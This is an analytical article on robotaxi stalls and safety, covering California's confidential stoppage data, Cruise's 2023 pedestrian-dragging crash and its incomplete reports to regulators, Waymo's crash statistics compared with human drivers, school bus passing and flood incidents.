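The commission asks companies to black out only individual cells in their tables. In practice, companies may redact vehicle numbers, trip details or entire numerical tables, according to Platform Aeronaut, which tracks the filings.

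Waymo's handling of the blackout data is an example of this arrangement. At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo representative Jack Stoddard said stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". He declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later Waymo published the figure of 1,593. It said the disclosure was voluntary and did not waive its claims over the same data in its quarterly reports.

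Companies can claim confidentiality on grounds of trade secrecy or privacy. Privacy is a reasonable concern for some fields, since the exact time and place of a stop might help somebody identify the passenger on board. A monthly total for the whole fleet doesn't raise that concern, so companies would have to justify withholding it as a trade secret. The total could help a competitor judge how mature Waymo's software is, but it could also help a city decide how many tow trucks it needs on New Year's Eve.

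In February 2026, San Francisco asked the commission to reject confidentiality claims over stoppage events as soon as possible. It warned of years of litigation, like the fight of more than a decade over data from ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft. City staff wanted to know where cars had stopped, for how long, and how close to fire stations and bus routes.

The commission's next proposal did not address the request. In the California Public Utilities Commission's draft *Track 1A Decision* (2026), published on 4 September, Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed simpler permit procedures, rules for airport service and requirements for new vehicle types. Companies would also have to disclose their operating areas, hours, road types and speeds in more of the state's programmes. All three members of the public who commented had asked for openness about what the state was authorising.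 The commission could vote on the draft on 8 October at the earliest. The draft doesn't mention the stoppage data, so adopting it would not make them public.

The stoppage reports also don't determine where Waymo may expand. When the company applied to serve more of California, San Diego's public transport agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco blackout. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff approved the application and ruled that the objection fell outside their review, which covered only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. They referred questions about safe driving to the DMV and broader policy questions to the commission's open rulemaking.

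New regulations let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations or speeds, or the weather in which its cars may drive, when public safety requires it, according to Sierra Daily News. To set a sensible limit for one district, the DMV would need to know how often cars stop there.

### Turning a count into a rate

Even the 1,593 long stops during the blackout don't give a usable rate. They average 1.9 per car for the 829 cars over 11 hours, but Waymo said only that each car operated in the area "for some amount of time". If every car drove for the full 11 hours, there was one long stop per 5.7 hours of driving. If the cars averaged five hours, there was one per 2.6 hours, and if they averaged three, one per 1.6 hours.

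Stops per mile would be better for comparing software versions, and stops per ride would be more useful to passengers, but Waymo hasn't published the miles or rides for the area that afternoon, so neither can be calculated. There is also no figure from an ordinary day for comparison, so 1.9 stops per car might be 50 times the normal level or only five times.

Complaints to Waymo can be measured per trip because trip counts are public. In the last quarter of 2025, riders in California requested 3.9 million trips, 40% more than in the previous quarter, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. Waymo received 13 complaints of all kinds per 100,000 completed trips, down from about 15.

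That rate comes to roughly 480 complaints in three months, about everything from lost property to blocked lanes. On 20 December alone, Waymo's cars had more than three times that many long stops, yet the complaint rate fell in the quarter that included the blackout. Most people delayed by a stalled car are not its passengers, and a driver stuck behind one is more likely to honk, call 311 or post a video than to write to Waymo. Complaints to the company are therefore a poor measure of how often its cars get stuck.

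### Is the problem shrinking or growing?

Waymo says its cars are getting better. It cites a falling rate of edge cases and fewer requests for remote help per mile, and it told CNN that it had cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than 50%. The drop in emergency calls has little bearing on stalls, because Waymo decides when to call emergency services about a sleeping rider and could halve the number by changing its staff's procedure.

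City officials describe the opposite trend. Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department said Waymos were now frequently blocking access to fire stations, which he hadn't seen in a few years, according to *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. "Their default is to freeze," he added. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police also complained of cars freezing, and thought Waymo had deployed too many too quickly. Futurism (2026) cited data from San Francisco's Traffic Management Center, obtained by Fast Company, to argue that robotaxis were draining the city's resources.

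Both sides can be right, because Waymo is talking about rates and the officials about totals. From the third quarter of 2025 to the fourth, complaints per trip fell by about 13%, but the number of complaints rose by about a fifth, from roughly 400 to 480, because there were so many more trips. Waymo's trips in California roughly tripled in a year and grew 26-fold in two years, according to The Overhead Wire's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo's Deadheading and Utilization*, which summarises data to September 2025. When trips triple, the number of stalls rises unless the rate per trip falls by at least two thirds.

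The share of stalls that people report also changes. After a widely shared video or a City Hall hearing, more drivers may know that they can call 311 about a robotaxi. If the share rises from one in 40 to one in 20, the city's count doubles even if the number of stalls stays the same. Reporting can also fall. A driver who passes a stuck Waymo every week may stop calling, and a firefighter who has learned to move one in a minute may not write it up.

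A fair comparison using the state's new data has to start with the second quarter of 2025, because companies reported stops differently before then. For the first three months of the year, the commission let them skip the question of whether a car had needed help, so that they had time to build their systems. They reported every stop of two minutes or more, which could include waits in ordinary traffic. From April they reported only the stops that needed help, and this change of definition would probably produce a sharp drop between the two quarters.

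The number of stalls has probably grown, given the increase in trips. Waymo's claim that the rate is falling is plausible but unproven, and most of the support for it comes from the company. Rabbitt's claim is more specific than a general complaint about stalls, and it could be tested with the withheld reports, in which Waymo has to state whether the car was blocking a fire station during each long stop. CPUC staff could count the yes answers for San Francisco each quarter and divide by the miles driven there, but the fire department can't because it doesn't have the reports.

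## Why did Cruise's service end while Waymo's grew?

On 12 December 2022, two years before California began collecting data on stuck robotaxis, the federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into Cruise, which then had about 242 cars. According to the opening notice, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), investigators would assess how often the cars became immobilised, for how long and how this affected safety. They would also look at cars that braked too hard.

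### The braking and immobilisation inquiry

Three crashes prompted the braking half of the inquiry. Each time, another road user came up fast behind a Cruise car with a safety driver, the car braked hard in response, and the other road user ran into the back of it. The crashes injured two people. Braking for a threat from behind usually makes things worse. If both vehicles are travelling at 25 mph and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap of about 17 m to allow for a 1.5-second reaction time.

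NHTSA had reports of the stalls from Cruise, the press and San Francisco's transport agencies, but no figure for them. It worried that passengers could get out into moving traffic, other drivers could swerve into an oncoming lane or a bike lane, and emergency crews could arrive late.

By the time the inquiry closed in August 2024, investigators had examined 7,632 episodes of hard braking, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024). They counted every episode above certain thresholds, whether or not braking was the right response. Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or pedestrian. Cruise recalled the software in nearly 1,200 cars because it could misjudge what a road user following closely was about to do, lose sensor precision when something was very near, or brake for a danger ahead that wasn't there. The company disputed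 the need for a recall but agreed to one to end the inquiry, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

The stalls did not lead to a recall. None of the stalls NHTSA reviewed had caused a crash or an injury, and it concluded that the risk depended heavily on where a car stopped and how visible its hazard lights made it. But NHTSA did not publish how many stalls there were or how long they lasted, and a stall can delay an ambulance without causing a crash. NHTSA also collected data from five other operators but published no comparison, which would have been the best evidence on whether Cruise's cars stalled or braked hard more often than Waymo's.

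### A fire engine and a halved fleet

In July 2023, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told investors that San Francisco could absorb at least several thousand robotaxis and that Cruise's fleet of 390 would grow several times over within six months. On 16 August, San Francisco (2023) cited the plan in a motion asking the CPUC to put on hold the permission it had given Cruise six days earlier. The city filed a similar motion about Waymo.

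By then, the public and city staff had reported more than 600 cases of driverless cars disrupting city streets. In one, on 17 May, a Cruise car drove into a work zone and stopped only when a flagger stepped in front of it. It left, circled the block and came back twice more. Cruise itself counted 177 cases in which its staff had to retrieve a car, with an average response time of 14 minutes.

On 17 August, the day after the city filed its motion, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and the car's passenger went to hospital. Greg Dieterich, Cruise's general manager in the city, said the engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light, which made its path harder for the car to work out (Hetzner, 2023, *GM’s Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco’s*). Fire engines do this routinely, so the software should have been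 ready for it. Cruise agreed with state officials to halve its San Francisco fleet immediately while they investigated.

### 2 October 2023, second by second

The fullest account of the crash that led to Cruise's suspension is in Cruise's (2024) filing with the CPUC. It contains two reviews that Cruise commissioned, a technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review of what Cruise told regulators. A Stanford CIS (2024) commentary pointed out that Exponent was known for working with defendants and that its analysis was heavily redacted. The public version still gives the times of the main events to a fraction of a second.

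At about 9:29 p.m., a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a green light at 5th and Market streets. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph without braking; the robotaxi is doing 17.6 mph in the next lane |
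| 0.78 before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| 0.25 before | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 after | It stops |
| 1.83 after | It starts moving again, with her underneath |
| 5.8 after | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 after | The robotaxi stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

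The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver in the robotaxi's position would probably have hit the woman too, because people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

The evidence that the software could not have avoided her is weaker. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before the impact to miss her completely. The Nissan had hit her about 2.1 seconds before the impact, so a car that braked promptly for that first collision would apparently have stopped in time, though Exponent doubted this. The robotaxi was tracking both the Nissan and the woman, and had predicted paths for them that could cross. But its planning software did not account for what would happen if they collided, which Exponent counted as a contributing factor.

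### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop and pulling over, depending partly on which side of the car had made contact. It inferred the side from the object's tracked position just before the impact. The woman was lying on the ground, and only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view of the lidar sensors. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. The car pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop it would have made after a frontal impact.

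The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move. But the map mislabelled that lane's edge, and the software did not recognize the spot as a place to stop. If either the map or the classification had been right, the car would probably have stayed still.

The car then had several seconds to detect its mistake. One of its left-side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

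### Why pulling out of traffic was the wrong move

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car left in a traffic lane blocks everyone behind it and can cause a second crash. San Francisco and NHTSA had both complained about this. Cruise's cars were also supposed to pull over after a moderate malfunction, and to stop in their lane only if the main driving system failed completely. When Cruise staff explained the crash to the DMV, they described the attempt to pull over as a minimal risk condition.

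Pulling over is low-risk only if nobody is under the car or against it. Suppose that dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until help arrives. The car should then pull over only if it is more than 99.99% sure that nobody is there. It cannot be that sure from the position, recorded just before the impact, of an object its sensors could barely detect.

Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A robotaxi has to rely on remote staff for this. In November 2023, Cruise declined to tell CNBC whether the car had called for help, but its notes from a meeting with the DMV that October show that the car was connected to remote staff when it moved. One remote worker later recalled seeing and hearing the bumps. But the car had stopped for less than a tenth of a second before moving again by itself,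 and the whole movement took seven seconds. Even staff who answered within three seconds would have had almost no time to understand the scene.

A car that stalls is much less dangerous. It can delay people or be hit, but staff have minutes to sort it out. A car programmed to clear the lane more readily will block fewer streets but will sometimes move when it shouldn't. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would stay put in the same situation. That is safer for anyone underneath, but it blocks more lanes after collisions.

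### What Cruise told the regulators

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise staff briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV that day without mentioning it. They planned to rely on a 45-second video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that had blamed their car for the first impact.

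The video played properly at the fourth meeting, which was with the city's transport, police and fire officials. One official asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it had. The DMV learned of the movement from another government agency.

NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement that the agency and Cruise signed in September 2024, records that Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash reports of 3 and 11 October and first described it on 3 November. But NHTSA received the full video on the first day, so it is hard to believe that Cruise planned to hide the dragging from everyone.

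On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether Cruise's vehicles could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. Within days Cruise paused driverless service in its other cities too. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

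Three penalties followed in 2024.

| Month | Authority | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | CPUC | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days |
| September | NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| November | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | A false report to NHTSA |

The CPUC's penalty was the maximum it could impose, at $7,500 a day, Claims Journal (2024) reported.

It is less clear whether Cruise meant to mislead anybody. Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, found that the evidence did not establish intent. But ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors agreed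 to defer the case for three years. The admission is stronger evidence than a review Cruise paid for, though a company may admit more in a settlement than prosecutors could have proved at trial.

Cruise's reports on other crashes were also incomplete. According to the consent order, the company reviewed its past reports and amended four about low-speed crashes to add details about its software's role. One of those crashes had prompted NHTSA's braking inquiry in 2022.

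### General Motors stops paying

On 10 December 2024, less than three months after the consent order, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. It planned to merge Cruise's engineers with its own and concentrate on driver assistance for private cars. *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle* (Krisher, 2024) described Cruise as money-losing and quoted GM's reasons: the time and resources needed to scale the business and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise* (Rivard, 2024) reported that more than $10 billion had gone into Cruise since 2016. The three penalties add up to about 0.02% of that, so the fines themselves can hardly have mattered.

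### Four explanations, compared with Waymo

Getting stuck did not end Cruise's service. Both companies' cars had blocked San Francisco's streets and fire crews by August 2023, when the CPUC still allowed both to charge for rides at any hour (CPUC, 2023). The federal inquiry into Cruise's stalls did not require Cruise to remedy them.

Cruise's software may well have been worse than Waymo's, but the public record isn't enough to tell. Cruise drew far more complaints than Waymo in Austin, but the city's log has no mileage figures. The software's response to the October collision was a serious fault, but nobody has published what a Waymo car would have done in the same position at that time. By Cruise's account, this was its first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles. With only one case, the true rate of such injuries could plausibly be anywhere from one in 200 million miles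 to one in 900,000.

The pace of Cruise's expansion doesn't explain the crash well, because the crash happened after Cruise had agreed to halve its San Francisco fleet. Companies with large fleets don't necessarily lose their permits either. Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the Bay Area by 2026, three times Cruise's whole fleet in July 2023. But Cruise's ambition to expand may have made its response to the crash worse. Its executives were trying to expand in San Francisco when the headlines appeared, and one wrote that night that the company was "under siege".

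Cruise's lack of candour is the best-supported cause of the suspension. The state settled for a smaller fleet after the fire engine collision but suspended the permits after the October crash. The injury was also much worse in October, so the DMV might have acted on safety alone, but it gave the failure to disclose as a separate ground in its order. Waymo has also kept plenty from the public, including its regular stoppage figures, but it sends that data to its regulator and claims confidentiality, whereas Cruise left the worst part of a crash out of a report.

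Waymo's milder treatment is weaker evidence of a difference between the two companies than it appears, because the DMV's powers had changed. When the department found problems with Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026, it barred the cars from freeways but let the city service continue. By then, new regulations let it restrict where a company could drive, so it could act without stopping the whole service.

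Cruise's service ended more because General Motors chose not to pay for its return than because of the suspension, which was not permanent. The DMV had set out what Cruise must do to get its permits back, and Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Alphabet, meanwhile, kept backing Waymo. It is impossible to know whether General Motors would have made the same choice without the crash, because the suspension made the business slower and more expensive to build. The suspension also left San Francisco's driverless taxi market to Waymo for more than a year, and driverless mileage in California kept growing without Cruise.

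## Is caution the price of safety?

Waymo's crash record is now long enough to test the argument that hesitant robotaxis crash less, and that this justifies a few blocked lanes. The cars do crash much less than human drivers, but the evidence that hesitation is the reason is much weaker.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo regularly publishes its crash rates beside those of human drivers in the same places. The newest release covers 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They also had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. Deaths alone are still too rare for a meaningful comparison.

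To estimate the crash rate of human drivers, Waymo uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties it serves, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the number of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to police.

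If Waymo divided the police figure by 0.68 in the last step, the uncorrected human rate was about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and using it would shrink Waymo's advantage from 82% to 74%. Some correction is fair, since Waymo has to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has also compared robotaxis with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that robotaxi companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate. The true gap is probably larger, because the human rate includes only crashes that people reported, and they report only about half.

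The results varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. According to Waymo's own release, its cars had 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different things, and Streetsblog SF (2026) suggested that the 35% figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. Still, the gap is a reason not to rely on a single number for San Francisco, where the cars' hesitation has caused the most trouble.

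### Which crashes the cars avoid

The breakdown by type says more about hesitation than the total does. These are the main types of injury crash in Waymo's release.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers over the same miles | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
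| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Follow-on from an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% fewer |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

By this estimate, nearly half of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided would have happened at intersections. A car avoids these crashes by stopping at red lights, watching every direction at once and giving way. Some of that is caution, such as waiting for a clear gap before turning across traffic, but it has very little to do with waiting behind a double-parked van.

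The main danger in passing a van is a head-on crash. Over the same miles, human drivers would have had about 437 crashes in which an airbag went off, and only 13 of those would have been head-on. Waymo had nine such head-on crashes, which is not a statistically significant difference. These counts leave out slow scrapes beside a van, and a crash with a person who steps out from behind one would be counted as a pedestrian crash. Even so, waiting behind a van, which annoys other drivers more than any other wait, guards against a small part of the crash total.

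Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is smallest in rear-end crashes, presumably because the driver behind has most of the control. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into the back of human-driven vehicles. If needless braking were a big problem, Waymos should have been hit from behind more often than human-driven vehicles.

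Newer data are less favorable to Waymo. Each two-vehicle crash of this type has one striking and one struck vehicle, so human drivers would be expected to strike another vehicle in about 85 of their 169 crashes and be struck in about 85. If Waymos strike other vehicles 91% less often, they did so in about eight crashes. In the remaining 80, another vehicle hit the Waymo, which is nearly as many as the 85 expected for human drivers. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human figure would be about 57, well below Waymo's.

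The mismatch may exist partly because Waymo counts every alleged injury, while the IIHS researchers assumed the police were probably not involved when a person complained of pain but left the scene. So it is unsettled whether hesitation makes rear-end collisions more likely, and the answer depends mostly on how many minor injuries, such as sore necks, human drivers never report.

### What critics object to

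Streetsblog SF's headline called the human standard "way too low". The average includes drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers, and Waymo acknowledges having no mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers. But to match Waymo's rate, a careful human would have to avoid more than four in five of the average driver's injury crashes.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) raised two caveats about the IIHS study that also apply to Waymo's figures. First, the cars weren't on freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Waymo excludes freeways for both its cars and human drivers, so its comparison isn't biased, but it doesn't cover freeway driving. Second, robotaxis often drive empty, with nobody aboard to injure. Waymo replies convincingly that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

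*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. One clear gap is fault, which Waymo doesn't publish because it regards fault as a legal question.

In September 2026 Waymo announced that its service had prevented injuries to at least 841 people. This assumes that every Waymo mile replaced a mile driven by a human, but some riders would have taken a bus or stayed at home. If only half of the miles replaced human driving, the service would have prevented about 330 injury crashes. It would cause more injury crashes than it prevents only if Waymo drove more than five miles for every human mile it replaced.

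### Who hit whom

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence on fault. One of the newsletter's writers read Waymo's federal reports on 78 driverless crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. The fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

| What happened | Crashes |
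|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Somebody crashed into a moving Waymo in another way | 12 |
| Other vehicles crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 |
| Responsibility was mixed or unclear | 4 |

In 24 of the 48 crashes in which a Waymo was hit from behind, it was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, as any driver should be. In six it was giving way to someone, and in four it had stopped for a passenger. One of the 48 crashes killed a motorcyclist, who hit a Waymo turning into a car park and landed in the path of another car. Waymo wrote all of these accounts and has an incentive to describe its crashes favourably.

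Understanding AI found that when the cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, although it wasn't cleared for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it. After two minutes and 18 seconds an SUV tried to pass and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

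Stopping can also harm someone the car has already hit. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph and got out. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency crews lifted the vehicle. In October 2023, by contrast, a Cruise car drove on with a woman underneath. Neither always staying put nor always clearing the lane is safe for a car that can't tell what is under its wheels.

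Only one of the 78 cases involved a moving Waymo that hit somebody and might plausibly share the blame. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. It braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact. The child had minor injuries, according to the National Transportation Safety Board.

The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a school zone with a 15 mph limit ended 40 feet away. Braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6², or 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15², or 225. If the Waymo had been driving a little more cautiously, at 15 mph, and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the child.

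### Harm that isn't a crash

Waymo counts a crash only if something touches its car, which matches how police records count vehicles. The comparison therefore leaves out the pickup truck's fall from US 101, which would be excluded anyway because it happened on a freeway. As Waymo points out, an unexpected stop does count if another vehicle runs into the stopped car. But the figures don't include delays, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late, as one did during the December 2025 blackout, a bus stuck behind a stalled car, or a fire engine that can't leave its station.

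The harm from crashes and the harm from delaying emergency crews can be compared only roughly. At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo's figures imply 12 fewer injury crashes a week, and almost one fewer crash a week that causes serious injury or death. Delays to emergency crews would have to seriously injure about 40 people a year to offset the reduction in these serious crashes. Nothing on the public record suggests harm on that scale, but nobody counts the patients harmed by delays, and Waymo keeps its stoppage data confidential.

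### "Confidently assertive"

If hesitation kept the cars safe, reducing it should lead to more crashes. Waymo came close to testing this in 2025. Chris Ludwick, the product director who explained the rule about double yellow lines, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said cars that are too passive become disruptive.

People in San Francisco noticed. Sophia Yen, a startup founder, compared two Waymos to aggressive New York taxi drivers after both changed lanes at once ahead of her in a tunnel that September. While Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk, a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. Another set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. One resident passed on a friend's story of a Waymo rolling through a stop sign, though Waymo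 says its cars are designed to stop fully.

The San Bruno police officers who stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn that September had also noticed that the cars had started to drive more like people, and had just been talking about it. They didn't write a ticket, and their department explained that its citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'", according to *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn* (Har, 2025).

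The crash data don't show a loss of safety so far. In the release that ran to December 2025, Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. The newest release adds 100 million miles and about 60 injury crashes, or 0.6 per million miles. In those added miles, Waymos hit and injured two pedestrians, where human drivers would have injured 27. Waymos also had only two side-by-side crashes, which careless lane changes should increase, where human drivers would have had 24.

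This is a crude test. The newest release adds Atlanta, including some miles from 2025, and the older one already contains several months of the new driving style. The human benchmark also fell slightly, which suggests Waymo's miles moved towards easier streets. Other software improvements could be hiding a loss of safety from the new style. But a large loss would probably have shown up by now, so at least some of the old hesitation did very little for safety.

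### Passing stopped school buses

A car programmed to avoid holding people up can also drive on when it should stop. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymos in Atlanta and Austin repeatedly drove past such buses, and NHTSA opened an inquiry in October.

Waymo traced the fault to a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). After a Waymo stopped, or began to stop, for the school bus, its software sometimes concluded that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and moved it out of the way. The feature already existed, but a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and the new predictions triggered the feature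 at the wrong moment. The timing fits the turn to assertive driving, though the filing doesn't connect the two.

Waymo identified the fault in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over waiting for a school bus. The recall covered 3,067 cars, and Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered the fix sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

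The software fix did not stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported that Austin's school district had counted 19 passes, five of them after Waymo sent a letter on 5 November reassuring the district about software updates. Some of those five cars may not yet have had the update, but that can't explain the district's later cases. Education Week (2026) reported that the count had reached 23 by late January and that violations had continued after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, which suggests that some came before the faulty release. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* concluded that the recall had not fully solved the problem. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported another pass in Austin on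 25 March.

The best-documented case happened on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a bus collecting children on East Oltorf Street, with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way correctly stopped, the first vehicle to do so. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

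Six vehicles passed that bus, five of them driven by people. A survey of school transport officials put the number of illegal passes at about 39.3 million a year, according to School Bus Fleet. Americans drive 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is about 12 passes per million miles. Waymo had driven 10.7 million miles in Austin by the end of 2025. If half of those miles fell within the school term, its 23 passes work out at about four per million miles.

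The comparison is rough, because the survey is an extrapolation and the Austin count depends on cameras on buses. Still, it suggests that Waymo was no worse than local drivers, and perhaps better. But a fleet whose cars all run the same program should be able to stop making a known mistake, and Waymo's kept making it.

### Driving into floods, and stopping at them

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away.

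The recall covered 3,791 cars because, on faster roads, they tended to slow for deep water without stopping. The filing gives no cause. The software may weigh the water against the danger of stopping in fast traffic, where a car behind may not react in time. If so, it would need stronger evidence of deep water to stop on a 40 mph road than on a quiet street.

That same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules, but not its driving software, to keep the cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall. It also suspended service in San Antonio for a time, according to Transport Topics (2026). S&P Global's *Waymo pauses US freeway robo-taxis to update software* reported that the company paused its freeway rides in May because of floods and construction zones.

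Seven months after San Antonio, the cars in San Francisco made the opposite mistake. The woman who filmed the stopped Waymo on Oak Street on 18 November complained that it was blocking the shallowest of the flooded lanes, Barmann reported. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger who had taken about 500 Waymo rides had been travelling for an hour and a half. His car had pulled over more than ten times, and the support line failed to connect. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused jams on flooded streets that day. Firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars in floodwater.

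Judging the water's depth is hard because the water hides the road. Lidar pulses mostly glance off still water or scatter from its surface, and cameras capture reflections. A detailed map could help, since the height of the road at the water's edge gives the water level. If the edge is at a mapped height of 10.0 m and the road dips to 9.4 m, the water is 60 cm deep at the lowest point, enough to sweep away most cars if it is flowing. Waymo hasn't said whether its cars do this, and the method fails if the water is moving downhill or has washed the road away.

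### One scale, or a misread scene?

A simple model shows how the same weakness can lead to both the seemingly rash error in San Antonio and the seemingly timid one on Oak Street. Suppose some streets have 10 cm of water, which a car can cross, and others have 50 cm, which it can't. The car estimates the depth with a typical error of 20 cm and refuses to cross if its estimate is above a set limit.

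| Typical error in the estimate | Limit | Stops needlessly at 10 cm | Drives into 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 30 cm | 16% | 16% |
| 20 cm | 10 cm | 50% | 2% |
| 10 cm | 30 cm | 2% | 2% |

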